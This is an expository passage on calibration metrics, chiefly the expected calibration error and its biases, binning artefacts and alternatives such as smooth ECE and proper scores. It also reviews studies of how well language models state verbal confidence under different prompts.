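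The signed gap needs no bins, but errors in opposite directions cancel. Here, the statements at 0.2 add 0.02 to the ECE but −0.02 to the signed gap. In the earlier example of a model that gave only the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 and was off by 0.4 at both, the errors cancel, so the signed gap is 0 while the ECE is 0.4. The ECE is never smaller than the absolute value of the signed gap, and the two are equal if no two bins err in opposite directions.

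### Why a constant forecast gets a perfect score

A forecaster who gives 0.46 to all 100 statements has one point on the diagram, at (0.46, 0.46). The point lies on the diagonal, so every measure of calibration error is zero.

| Forecast | ECE | Maximum error | Signed gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.229 |
| 0.46 for every statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2484 |

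An evaluator who looked only at the ECE would therefore rank the uninformative forecast first, while the Brier score ranks the model first.

Choosing 0.46 requires knowing how many statements are true, but a forecaster can lower the ECE without that knowledge. The model's average stated probability was 0.53. If it had given 0.53 to every statement, its ECE would have fallen from 0.11 to 0.07, while its Brier score would have worsened from 0.229 to 0.253. Using the average lowers the ECE whenever the stated probabilities are too high in some bins and too low in others, because the errors cancel. The ECE is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and a model trained only to minimise it could do well by discarding information that helps separate true statements from false ones.

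A model can also discriminate almost perfectly and still have a substantial ECE. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, on 1,000 simulated cases and tested it on another 1,000. It classified 99 percent correctly. Its area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, was 1.00 after rounding, but its ECE was 0.14. Their correction method, which replaces the classifier's scores with observed frequencies averaged over several sets of bins, reduced the ECE to 0.00 without reducing the accuracy.

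Evaluators can guard against misreading the ECE by reporting it with a measure of discrimination or a proper score. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score AI agents' stated confidence on calibration (1 minus the ECE), discrimination (the area under the ROC curve) and 1 minus the Brier score. Only the last of these counts towards their overall measure of reliability.

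### Neural networks in 2017 and after

Guo and colleagues studied networks that classify images and documents. The output layer of such a network gives a probability to every class, and the network's confidence is the highest of these. Work from 2005 had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. To see whether this still held, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with a much newer 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

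| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 55.1% | 4.85% | 1.66 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 72.2% | 16.53% | 1.50 |
| ResNet after temperature scaling | 72.2% | 1.26% | 1.04 |

The ResNet was right much more often than LeNet, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy, and its ECE was more than three times LeNet's. The ResNet nevertheless had the lower logarithmic loss, a proper score on which lower is better. As in the comparison between the model and the constant forecast above, the predictor with worse calibration was better overall.

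Most of the networks in the study had an ECE between 4 and 10 percent. In experiments that varied one feature at a time, calibration worsened as networks became deeper or wider. It also worsened with batch normalization, a technique that stabilises training, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues proposed a mechanism, though they did not claim to have shown causes. Training minimises the logarithmic loss on the training images. Once the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. It then also becomes more confident on new images, which it often misclassifies. Late in one training run, the loss on test images rose while the test error fell from 29 to 27 percent.

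Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number T before converting them to probabilities. For raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the highest probability is 0.67 when T is 1 and 0.51 when T is 2. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Guo and colleagues chose T on a separate set of images, and this one adjustment reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.26 percent. Most of its miscalibration was therefore general overconfidence.

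The finding was about the networks of 2017 and did not generalize to all later ones. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that some of the newest and most accurate families, such as the Vision Transformer, were also among the best calibrated. Larger models still tended to have a higher ECE than smaller ones in the same family.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image classifiers were underconfident on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2 percent and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8 percent and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. ConvNeXt's points lie above the diagonal in the reliability diagram, which shows that it was underconfident, whereas the old ResNet was overconfident. The ECE alone shows only that ConvNeXt's error was smaller than the ResNet's.

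Because ECE ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, it can also improve as a model gets worse. When Hekler and colleagues tested the newer networks on increasingly corrupted images, accuracy fell but ECE improved. Corruption usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which offset the networks' initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images then made calibration worse. For EVA, another of the newer networks, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second most severe level of corruption and by 0.034 at the most severe.

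### Several possible answers

With more than two classes, a forecast is a whole distribution, and there are three common ways to define calibration for it.

Top-answer calibration considers only the class with the highest probability. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among all top answers given probability p, a fraction p are correct. Guo and colleagues measured calibration this way, and Lane calls it the most common form. If a model gives only one answer and one probability, this is the only form of calibration that can be checked.

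Class-by-class calibration requires, for every class k, that a share p of the cases to which the model gives probability p of class k belong to that class. The evaluator can compute an ECE for each class and average them. The original ECE of Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues was for two-class problems and used the probability of the positive class.

Calibration of the whole distribution is stricter. Among cases where the model predicts the same distribution over the classes, each class must occur as often as its predicted probability implies.

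Top-answer calibration can look perfect when class-by-class calibration is poor. Suppose a model judges 100 statements. It gives 50 of them a 0.2 probability of being true, and 15 of these (30%) are true. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.8, and 45 of these (90%) are true. Its top answer is "false" for the first 50 and "true" for the rest, always with a confidence of 0.8. It is right 35 times in the first group and 45 times in the second, so 80 of its 100 top answers are right and the top-answer ECE is 0.

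For the probabilities of "true", the observed frequencies are 0.3 where the model said 0.2 and 0.9 where it said 0.8, so the ECE is 0.10 for "true" and likewise for "false". The model consistently gives "true" too little probability. This does not show up in the top-answer check because that check pools "true" answers, which are right more often than the model says, with "false" answers, which are right less often. A user who relied on the "false" answers would find 30 percent of them wrong, not the expected 20 percent.

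However, the average ECE over K classes can't exceed 2/K, because the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies each add up to 1 over the classes. With 100 classes the maximum is 0.02, so even terrible calibration gives a low value compared with a top-answer ECE.

A model can also pass both the top-answer and the class-by-class checks while its whole distributions are wrong. In this invented example, a forecaster issues each of four forecasts on 100 days:

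| Forecast: snow, rain, dry | Observed: snow, rain, dry |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.0, 0.8 |

The top answer is always "dry", and its probability always matches the observed frequency. Snow falls on 30 percent of all the days with a snow forecast of 0.3 and on 10 percent of those with a forecast of 0.1, and the same is true of rain. But no row has the right probabilities for both snow and rain. On the days in the last row, snow is twice as likely as forecast, which matters to anyone deciding whether to grit the roads. Lane points out more generally that whole-distribution calibration can be important for safety when the right action depends on unlikely but serious outcomes.

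Few evaluators could check whole distributions directly, because the number of possible distributions grows quickly with the number of options. A model that divides probability among four options in steps of 0.1 can give 286 distributions, and an evaluator would need enough cases of each one to estimate how often each option is correct.

An uninformative forecast can meet even this strict requirement. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows that a predictor that ignores its input and always gives the overall frequency of each class is calibrated in the whole-distribution sense. In the weather example, those frequencies are 0.2 for snow, 0.2 for rain and 0.6 for dry. A forecaster who repeated them every day would pass all three checks. The forecaster in the table fails the strictest check, even though they can tell drier days from wetter ones.

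## Errors in the binned estimate, and the measures proposed instead

The ECE of a test set is an estimate of a model's long-run calibration error. From about 2019, machine-learning researchers began to examine how accurate that estimate is. They found that chance alone produces a sizeable ECE in small test sets, and that the ECE can depend on where the evaluator puts the bin edges.

### Chance differences count as error

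Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to 20 independent statements and is perfectly calibrated, so each statement has an even chance of being true. Exactly ten will be true in only about 18 percent of such samples. In all the others the observed frequency differs from 0.5, and the ECE counts the difference as error whichever way it goes. The expected gap is 0.088. With 200 statements it is still 0.028. For n statements with stated probability p, it is roughly

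expected gap ≈ √(2p(1 − p)/(πn))

These gaps don't cancel between bins, because the ECE ignores their signs. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 200 statements evenly over the ten probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, its expected ECE would be about 0.07. The model in the invented set of 100 statements had an ECE of 0.11, while a perfectly calibrated model that used 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 as often as it did would have an expected ECE of 0.054.

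The bias is largest for well-calibrated models. If the long-run frequency in a bin equals the stated probability, any sampling error moves the observed frequency away from that probability. If the two are far apart, sampling error moves the observed frequency closer to the stated probability about as often as it moves it further away, so the errors average out over repeated samples.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). They gave a simulated classifier the confidence values typical of a real image network, made it perfectly calibrated, and drew a million test sets of 200 cases each. The usual estimate with 15 equal-width bins still systematically showed large calibration errors. In another simulation, evaluators needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a calibration error of 2 percent, and with fewer than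 500 cases they could reliably detect only errors above 10 percent. These thresholds do not apply exactly to the ordinary ECE, because Roelofs and colleagues used the root of the mean squared gap instead of the mean absolute gap. They still give reason for caution about small tests of language models, such as the 200-question test that ffrench-Constant and colleagues used.

### How the bins change the result

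Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 50 statements, of which 60 percent are true, and 0.8 to each of another 50, of which 90 percent are true. Both probabilities are off by 0.1, in opposite directions. If both fall in the same bin, the bin's mean stated probability and observed frequency are both 0.75, so the errors cancel.

| Bins | Stated probabilities | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of equal width | 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.10 |
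| Five of equal width, each including its upper edge | 0.7 and 0.8 | 0 |
| Five of equal width, each including its lower edge | 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Five of equal width, each including its upper edge | 0.7 and 0.81 | 0.095 |

The second and third rows differ only in which bin gets the value 0.8. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) includes each bin's upper edge, while *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) includes the lower edge. In the last row, the model states 0.81 instead of 0.8, which is closer to the observed 0.9, yet the ECE rises from 0 to 0.095.

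Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, binning never increases the measured calibration error and can hide almost any amount of it. For any fixed set of bins and any model whose probabilities vary continuously, there is a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested an image classifier on 25,000 photographs. Its measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but at least twice that with finer bins.

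Using more bins leaves fewer cases in each, which increases the bias from chance. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes the choice of how many bins to use as a trade-off between bias and variance. In simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grew with sample size, and that the binned estimate could be too high or too low. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. The networks' confidence values were mostly high, so equal-width bins put most cases in the top bin and left few in the others.

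Roelofs and colleagues choose the number of equal-count bins automatically, increasing it for as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. They justify this rule by arguing that a well-trained classifier should be right more often when it is more confident. This argument depends on how classifiers learn their probabilities, so it doesn't directly apply to numbers that a language model writes as text.

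### Round numbers

Language models tend to state their confidence in round numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence was mostly between 80 and 100 percent and mostly a multiple of 5. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), most confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 took one of two or three values, such as 95 and 100, so most equal-width bins were empty or nearly empty. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, changing the number of bins between 10 and 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13 percent. A change of that size, such as from 0.100 to 0.113, is small for a single model but enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

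The placement of bin edges matters more when the stated probabilities are round numbers, because with ten equal-width bins every multiple of 0.1 lies on an edge. If bins include their upper edge, 0.95 and 1.00 share the top bin, and an error at one value can cancel an error at the other. Twenty bins separate the two values if each bin includes its upper edge, but if bins include their lower edge, the top bin runs from 0.95 to 1.00 and still holds both.

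Equal-count bins don't work well either. If a model states 0.95 for 60 percent of its answers, dividing the answers into ten equal bins means splitting the 0.95 answers among several bins. The split would be arbitrary, and chance differences in accuracy between those bins would add to the ECE.

A better option is to treat each distinct stated value as its own bin. The observed frequency at 0.95 estimates P(Y = 1 | stated 0.95), the quantity in the definition of calibration. Errors at different values cannot cancel, and there are no bin edges to choose. Kumar and colleagues showed that a finite set of output values makes calibration error measurable, and they proposed rounding a classifier's probabilities to such a set. The probabilities of a language model that states only a few round numbers already form such a set, so they need no rounding.

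Ordinary bins sometimes keep every distinct confidence value separate. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes eight answers to each mathematics problem and uses the share that agree with the most common answer as the confidence. This share measures agreement and is not a stated probability, but it also takes few values, the multiples of 1/8. Each of these falls into a different one of the ten bins.

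Giving each stated value its own bin works only if each value has enough cases. By the formula above, reducing the expected chance gap to 0.05 takes about 64 cases at a stated probability of 0.5 and about 23 at 0.9. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model never states the same number twice and spreads its numbers evenly from 0 to 1. Each bin then has one case, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1, and the expected ECE is 0.33. The ECE here is the average distance between probability and outcome, which is the improper linear score. The evaluator therefore needs to merge rare values with their neighbours, using a rule chosen before looking at the outcomes.

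### Subtracting the bias

If q is the long-run frequency at a stated probability p, the squared gap in a sample of n cases has the expected value (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/n. The second term is pure chance. An evaluator can estimate it from the observed frequency f and subtract it:

corrected squared gap = (p − f)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1)

Meteorologists published this correction in 2012. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) arrived at the same formula for medical classifiers, and in its tests on synthetic data with no calibration error, the corrected estimates were closer to 0 than the ordinary ones. For the set of 100 statements, the correction gives:

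| Stated probability | Squared gap | Estimated chance part | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | −0.0023 |
| 0.6 | 0.0100 | 0.0086 | 0.0014 |
| 0.9 | 0.0400 | 0.0072 | 0.0328 |
| Weighted average | 0.0160 | 0.0067 | 0.0093 |

The ordinary weighted average, 0.0160, is Murphy's reliability term, and chance accounts for an estimated two fifths of it. Nearly all of the rest comes from the statements at 0.9. The corrected value at 0.2 is negative because the gap there is smaller than chance would usually produce. Setting negative values to 0 would bring back part of the bias, so the evaluator should average them unchanged. The formula needs at least two cases at each stated probability.

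Kumar and colleagues showed that, to estimate the squared calibration error to within half its value, the ordinary estimate needs a sample that grows in proportion to the number of distinct values B. The corrected estimate needs a sample that grows only with √B, up to logarithmic factors, provided no value is too rare. They tested the correction by drawing small samples from 7,000 images and comparing the estimates with the error on all 7,000. With 100 bins, the corrected estimates were much closer. With ten bins, the results were mixed, although the correction avoided the worst mistakes. For a language model that uses five or six round numbers, the correction may therefore matter less than the choice of bins, unless the sample is small.

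The ECE itself is harder to correct because it uses absolute values. Kumar and colleagues proposed simulating new frequencies around the observed ones, measuring how much this raises the ECE on average, and subtracting the increase. This lowers the ECE of the 100 statements from 0.11 to about 0.099. Even in a large sample, the method, which they called a heuristic, removes only about two fifths of the bias for a perfectly calibrated model, because the simulation starts from observed frequencies that chance has already moved away from the stated probabilities.

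In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the squared correction with equal-count bins did better than their own method for perfectly calibrated models, but their method did better for models as miscalibrated as real image networks. Both did better than the usual estimate with 15 equal-width bins.

### Smooth ECE

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) replaces the bins with a weighted average over nearby probabilities. It addresses jumps in the ECE, which can occur even without bins. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to every statement and half of them are true, so its ECE is 0. If each probability then moves by only 0.01, to 0.51 for the true statements and 0.49 for the false ones, the ECE jumps to 0.49, because every statement at 0.51 is true and every statement at 0.49 is false.

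Smooth ECE starts from the residual yᵢ − pᵢ of each case and spreads it over the neighbouring probabilities with a bell-shaped weight K of width σ:

smooth ECE at width σ = ∫ |(1/N) Σ K(t, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ)| dt

Residuals of opposite sign cancel if their probabilities are close together compared with the smoothing width σ. Increasing σ can therefore lower the value but never raise it, and the value equals σ at exactly one width. That value is the smooth ECE, so the evaluator has no setting to choose. In the example, moving the probabilities to 0.49 and 0.51 raises the smooth ECE from 0 to only about 0.06.

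Błasiok and Nakkiran showed something similar with simulated data. They raised the probabilities of true cases and lowered those of false cases, none by more than 0.05. The ECE with 20 bins rose from 0.06 to 0.31, while the smooth ECE hardly changed. They treat the jump as a mistake because they measure miscalibration by how far the probabilities would have to move to become calibrated. They proved that this distance is at most twice the smooth ECE. The bound in the other direction is weak, since a smooth ECE of 0.05 guarantees only that the distance is at least 0.0006.

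Smoothing doesn't remove the bias from small samples. If a model states only one probability, it has no gaps at other probabilities to cancel, so the smooth ECE equals the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. The calibrated model with 20 statements at 0.5 therefore has an expected smooth ECE of 0.088. For the 100 statements, the smooth ECE is 0.107, close to the ordinary 0.11, because the stated probabilities (0.2, 0.6 and 0.9) are far apart.

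Błasiok and Nakkiran acknowledge that giving each probability its own bin is reasonable when a forecaster uses only a few. Their example is Finnish rain forecasts in multiples of 10 percent, which resemble the round numbers that language models state. Smooth ECE is more useful when a model writes many different numbers, such as 0.72, 0.75 and 0.78, with few cases at each. A paper that uses it should cite the definition, because Lane lists a different measure with the same name that uses a fixed width of 0.01. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) proposes another continuous measure, based on smoothing the log-odds of the probabilities.

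### Intervals and tests

A bootstrap interval shows how much an estimate might vary with a different sample. The evaluator draws N cases from the test set with replacement, computes the ECE, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results. The evaluator can also compare two models this way if each draw uses the same questions for both.

An interval computed from redrawn samples can be misleading for the ECE. Suppose a model gives 20 statements a probability of 0.5 and exactly ten are true, so the ECE is 0. Most redrawn samples have more or fewer than ten true statements, and the average ECE across all redrawn samples is 0.088. Redrawing adds random variation to what is already in the data, so the interval tends to be too high. An interval that excludes 0 therefore isn't evidence of miscalibration, also because even a calibrated model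 rarely has an ECE of exactly 0.

A calibration test estimates how often a perfectly calibrated model would do as badly. The evaluator keeps the stated probabilities and simulates new outcomes from them, so a statement given 0.9 is true with probability 0.9. For the 100 statements, a calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.11 or more in about 3 percent of samples. This is moderate evidence of miscalibration. The gap at 0.9 would seem to be stronger evidence if someone singled it out after seeing the results. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) applies a more general test to calibration.

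A model that passes such a test may still be badly calibrated, because the test can miss large errors when the sample is small. With enough data, a model will fail even if its error is trivial. Both the test and the bootstrap assume that cases are independent, but statements about players in the same game are not independent.

### Reporting a proper score beside the ECE

The ECE is still useful despite these faults because it is in units of probability and, unlike the Brier score, measures calibration alone. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* acknowledges that the ECE depends on the bins but reports it because it is easy to interpret and standard in earlier work.

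Used alone, it can still favour the less informative of two signals. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared verbal confidence with a probe, which estimates confidence from a model's internal activations, on the same 842 questions:

| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.0366 | 0.0326 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
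| Internal probe | 0.0500 | 0.0338 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |

Verbal confidence has the lower ECE, but the difference almost disappears with 10 bins instead of 15. Chance could also account for much of both values, since a perfectly calibrated signal spread evenly over five bins would have an expected ECE of about 0.025 on this many questions. The probe has the better Brier score because it separates right from wrong answers better. Verbal confidence stayed near the base rate of 0.28 and never exceeded 0.50 in nine of the ten groups of questions.

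Smooth ECE diagrams also leave out sharpness, according to *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024), which found that the omission made two recalibration methods much harder to compare. The paper proposes plotting calibration and sharpness together, using the Brier score.

*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also criticizes the binned estimate because averaging within bins almost hides a single wildly wrong prediction. Any measure of calibration has this problem, but the Brier score does penalize such a prediction.

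The Brier score also needs no bins, and its average over independent cases is an unbiased estimate of its long-run value. The average still varies by chance, and for the 100 statements its approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0.18 to 0.28. When the squared errors are compared statement by statement, the model's are on average 0.019 lower than those of a constant 0.46. The interval for that difference runs from 0.073 lower to 0.034 higher, so 100 statements are too few to establish that this model does better than the constant.

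## Asking language models for a probability, from 2022

Until 2022, researchers mostly measured the calibration of language models from token probabilities, much as Guo and colleagues had used the output layers of image classifiers. Lin and colleagues then trained GPT-3 to write a probability after its answer. To their knowledge, it was the first model to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in natural language. Chat models soon made stated probabilities common, because anyone can ask a chat model how sure it is, while many companies don't give access to token probabilities.

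### Training GPT-3 to state a probability

Lin and colleagues built a test called CalibratedMath from 21 kinds of arithmetic question, which they split into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format. The training questions mostly involve adding or subtracting. They measured the share of 100 questions that GPT-3 answered correctly in each sub-task, then trained it to state that share as its confidence after every answer in the sub-task. In one example, GPT-3 correctly answers "What is 7 less than 58?" with 51, but the target confidence is 44% because it got only 44% of that sub-task right. They acknowledged that this method gives some answers the wrong target.

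They tested the trained model on two other kinds of question. Multi-answer questions have several right answers ("Name any prime number below 208"), and Multiply-divide questions have one. They kept the answers GPT-3 had given before training and scored only the probabilities. For comparison, they also scored the token probability of the answer, the token probability of "True" from a copy of GPT-3 trained to judge the answers, and the constant probability that best fitted the training questions. Their calibration error is the average gap between probability and accuracy over bins with equal numbers of cases.

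| Source of the probability | Multi-answer: Brier score | Multi-answer: calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier score | Multiply-divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Token probability of "True" | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

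The stated numbers did best on Multi-answer questions. On Multiply-divide questions, they did no better than the constant and worse than both kinds of token probability.

Even the Multi-answer result depends heavily on the choice of constant. The constant's two scores there imply that it was about 0.26 and that about 58 percent of the answers were right. A constant of 0.58 would have scored 0.244, reducing the skill score of the stated numbers from 0.35 to 0.10. The stated numbers therefore beat the original constant mostly because they were higher on an easier set of questions, and less because they separated right answers from wrong ones within that set.

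GPT-3 might also have learned a crude rule, such as stating low numbers when the question contains long integers. To check this, Lin and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. The model's Brier score was clearly worse than that of GPT-3's stated probabilities on Multiply-divide questions (0.177 against 0.127), but almost as good on Multi-answer questions (0.297 against 0.290). The scores for the stated probabilities in this comparison differ from those in the table.

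GPT-3 was nearly as well calibrated with 50 worked examples in its prompt as it was after fine-tuning. But in that experiment, Lin and colleagues averaged the five most probable tokens instead of taking the number GPT-3 wrote, so the result partly reflects token probabilities.

### Chat models in 2023

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied how well models at the AI company Anthropic could judge their own answers. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. The researchers also had models propose an answer, asked them whether it was correct, and measured the probability they assigned to "True". They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were less well calibrated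 there. The results suggested that models hold usable information about their own correctness, although the models did not write any of these probabilities themselves.

Companies then began to train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, explained that this can make token probabilities less calibrated, because it encourages a model to put its probability on the preferred answer rather than spread it in line with how often each answer is right. To test whether stated probabilities suffered less, they gave 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science questions (SciQ) and 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) to five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of the models, so the researchers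 estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share that matched the most common one.

They reported that stated probabilities often had about half the ECE of the sampled shares, but their tables show that this depended on how they asked. When a model gave one guess and a probability, the stated probabilities had a lower ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, but it was at most half as large in only three. When the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and they scored the most probable one, the ECE was at most half as large in eight of the 15.

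A lower ECE didn't always mean more informative probabilities. On TriviaQA, the stated probabilities with one guess had a lower ECE than the sampled shares for all five models. But after temperature scaling of both, the sampled shares had the better Brier score for four of the five. For Claude 1, the Brier score was 0.117 with sampled shares and 0.160 with stated probabilities. On TruthfulQA, the stated probabilities had the better Brier score for every model.

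*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) was less encouraging about stated confidence. It found that miscalibration persisted across ways of asking, according to Cacioli (2026, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*). Later work also cites it for finding that stated confidence tends to cluster near the top of the scale regardless of performance. The two studies are compatible, because halving a large error can still leave a large one. With one guess, GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA fell from 0.445 to 0.350, so its stated probabilities were still off by 35 points on average.

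### How the way of asking changes the result

Tian and colleagues tried the most ways of asking on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. These are its ECEs:

| How GPT-3.5 gave its confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Number, one guess, same turn | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Number, four guesses, same turn | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
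| Number, one guess, separate turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Number, four guesses, separate turn | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| Number, after written reasoning, separate turn | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Phrase, same turn, values from a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, same turn, values fitted to data | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

On SciQ, the same model's ECE on the same questions ranges from 0.064 to 0.340 depending on the prompt. A report of a model's calibration therefore needs to include the exact prompt.

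Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering why they might be wrong. Listing alternatives seems mainly to lower the stated probabilities overall. With one guess on SciQ, temperature scaling alone cut the ECE from 0.234 to 0.084. After scaling, four guesses had almost the same Brier score as one (0.209 against 0.214).

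With one guess, GPT-3.5 was worse calibrated on all three sets when it gave its probability in a second turn than when it gave the answer and probability together. With four guesses, using a second turn made calibration slightly better on TriviaQA and worse on the other two sets.

**Before or after reasoning.** Tian and colleagues found that written reasoning before the answer gave a slightly lower ECE than a separate turn without reasoning, but a higher ECE than asking for one guess and a number together. They concluded that reasoning did not improve stated calibration. They tested a chat model from 2023, and models since trained to reason at length may behave differently. Reasoning also distorts comparisons with token probabilities. Michael and colleagues pointed out that when a model repeats an answer it has already named in its reasoning, that answer gets a high token probability.

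Tian and colleagues also let models choose from phrases between "Almost no chance" and "Almost certain". They converted each phrase to a number using either a survey of 123 people or the share of the model's answers that were right when it used that phrase on other questions. The second conversion is a form of recalibration, so its low ECE isn't comparable with that of raw numbers. Lin and colleagues had found that GPT-3 did about as well with words as with numbers. Words with no meaning on a scale, such as "john" and "sam", worked slightly better than "low" and "high", because GPT-3 learned their meaning in training.

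In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared formats for stating confidence by training Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, to use each one. On tasks unlike the training questions, the labels "low", "medium" and "high" had a lower ECE than probabilities (0.24 against 0.33). But the labels separated right from wrong answers less well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.64 against 0.69.

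In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested how a prompt's wording affects stated confidence. They kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence in it in seven ways, varying the scale, the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and the use of phrases. GPT-4o's stated confidence in one answer about a children's television series ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. Across nine models, stated confidence varied more with the prompt than any of the four other confidence measures they tested, and it varied most in the smaller models.

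That ranking isn't entirely fair to stated confidence. Xia and colleagues tested the other measures by changing the instruction for answering the question, which was a milder change than switching the confidence question from numbers to phrases. The more basic problem is that their seven prompts would give seven reliability diagrams for the same answers. An evaluator can avoid picking a flattering prompt by choosing the prompt in advance, or by reporting the range of results over several prompts.

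### Replies without a usable number

Models sometimes refuse to give a probability, break the required format or run out of space before they finish. The simplest way to handle these replies is to drop them. Michael and colleagues dropped replies they couldn't parse, replies that gave zero to every option, and 54 replies that hedged with words such as "maybe". To compare all the models on the same questions, they then kept only those for which every model had given a usable answer. This left 995 of 1,000 science questions but only 86 of the 230 law-school logic puzzles, on which the models were often wrong.

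Dropping replies can make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states 0.8 for 80 of them, of which 64 are right. The other 20 replies contain an answer but no probability, and only five are right. If those 20 are dropped, the ECE is 0 and the accuracy is 80 percent, but the accuracy over all 100 questions is 69 percent. Filling in 0.5 for the missing probabilities would raise the ECE to 0.05. The model stated no probability for those 20 questions, so neither ECE is the correct one, but reporting both with the share of usable replies shows how much the handling of missing probabilities matters.

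Evaluators may need to adjust even usable numbers. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option in multiple-choice questions, and divided each by the total if they did not add up to 1. If a model gives four options 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, its confidence in the first is recorded as 0.5. The evaluator then measures the calibration of this adjusted number rather than the 0.8 a user would read.

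The evaluator also needs to decide which answers are right. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judge whether an answer matched the reference answer, so the judge's mistakes affect the measured calibration.

### Phrases as distributions

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) represents a phrase such as "likely" by a distribution over probabilities from 0 to 1, because a single number would ignore the range of probabilities that people mean by it. Each distribution is fitted to a survey of how people understand the phrase. "Maybe", for example, could have a curve that peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends.

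With a distribution, a case no longer belongs to one bin. If the curve for "maybe" has 30 percent of its area between 0.4 and 0.6, a case with that phrase counts as 0.3 of a case in that bin. Write aₙₘ for the share of case n that falls in bin m. The observed frequency in the bin is then a weighted average of the outcomes:

fₘ = Σₙ aₙₘyₙ / Σₙ aₙₘ

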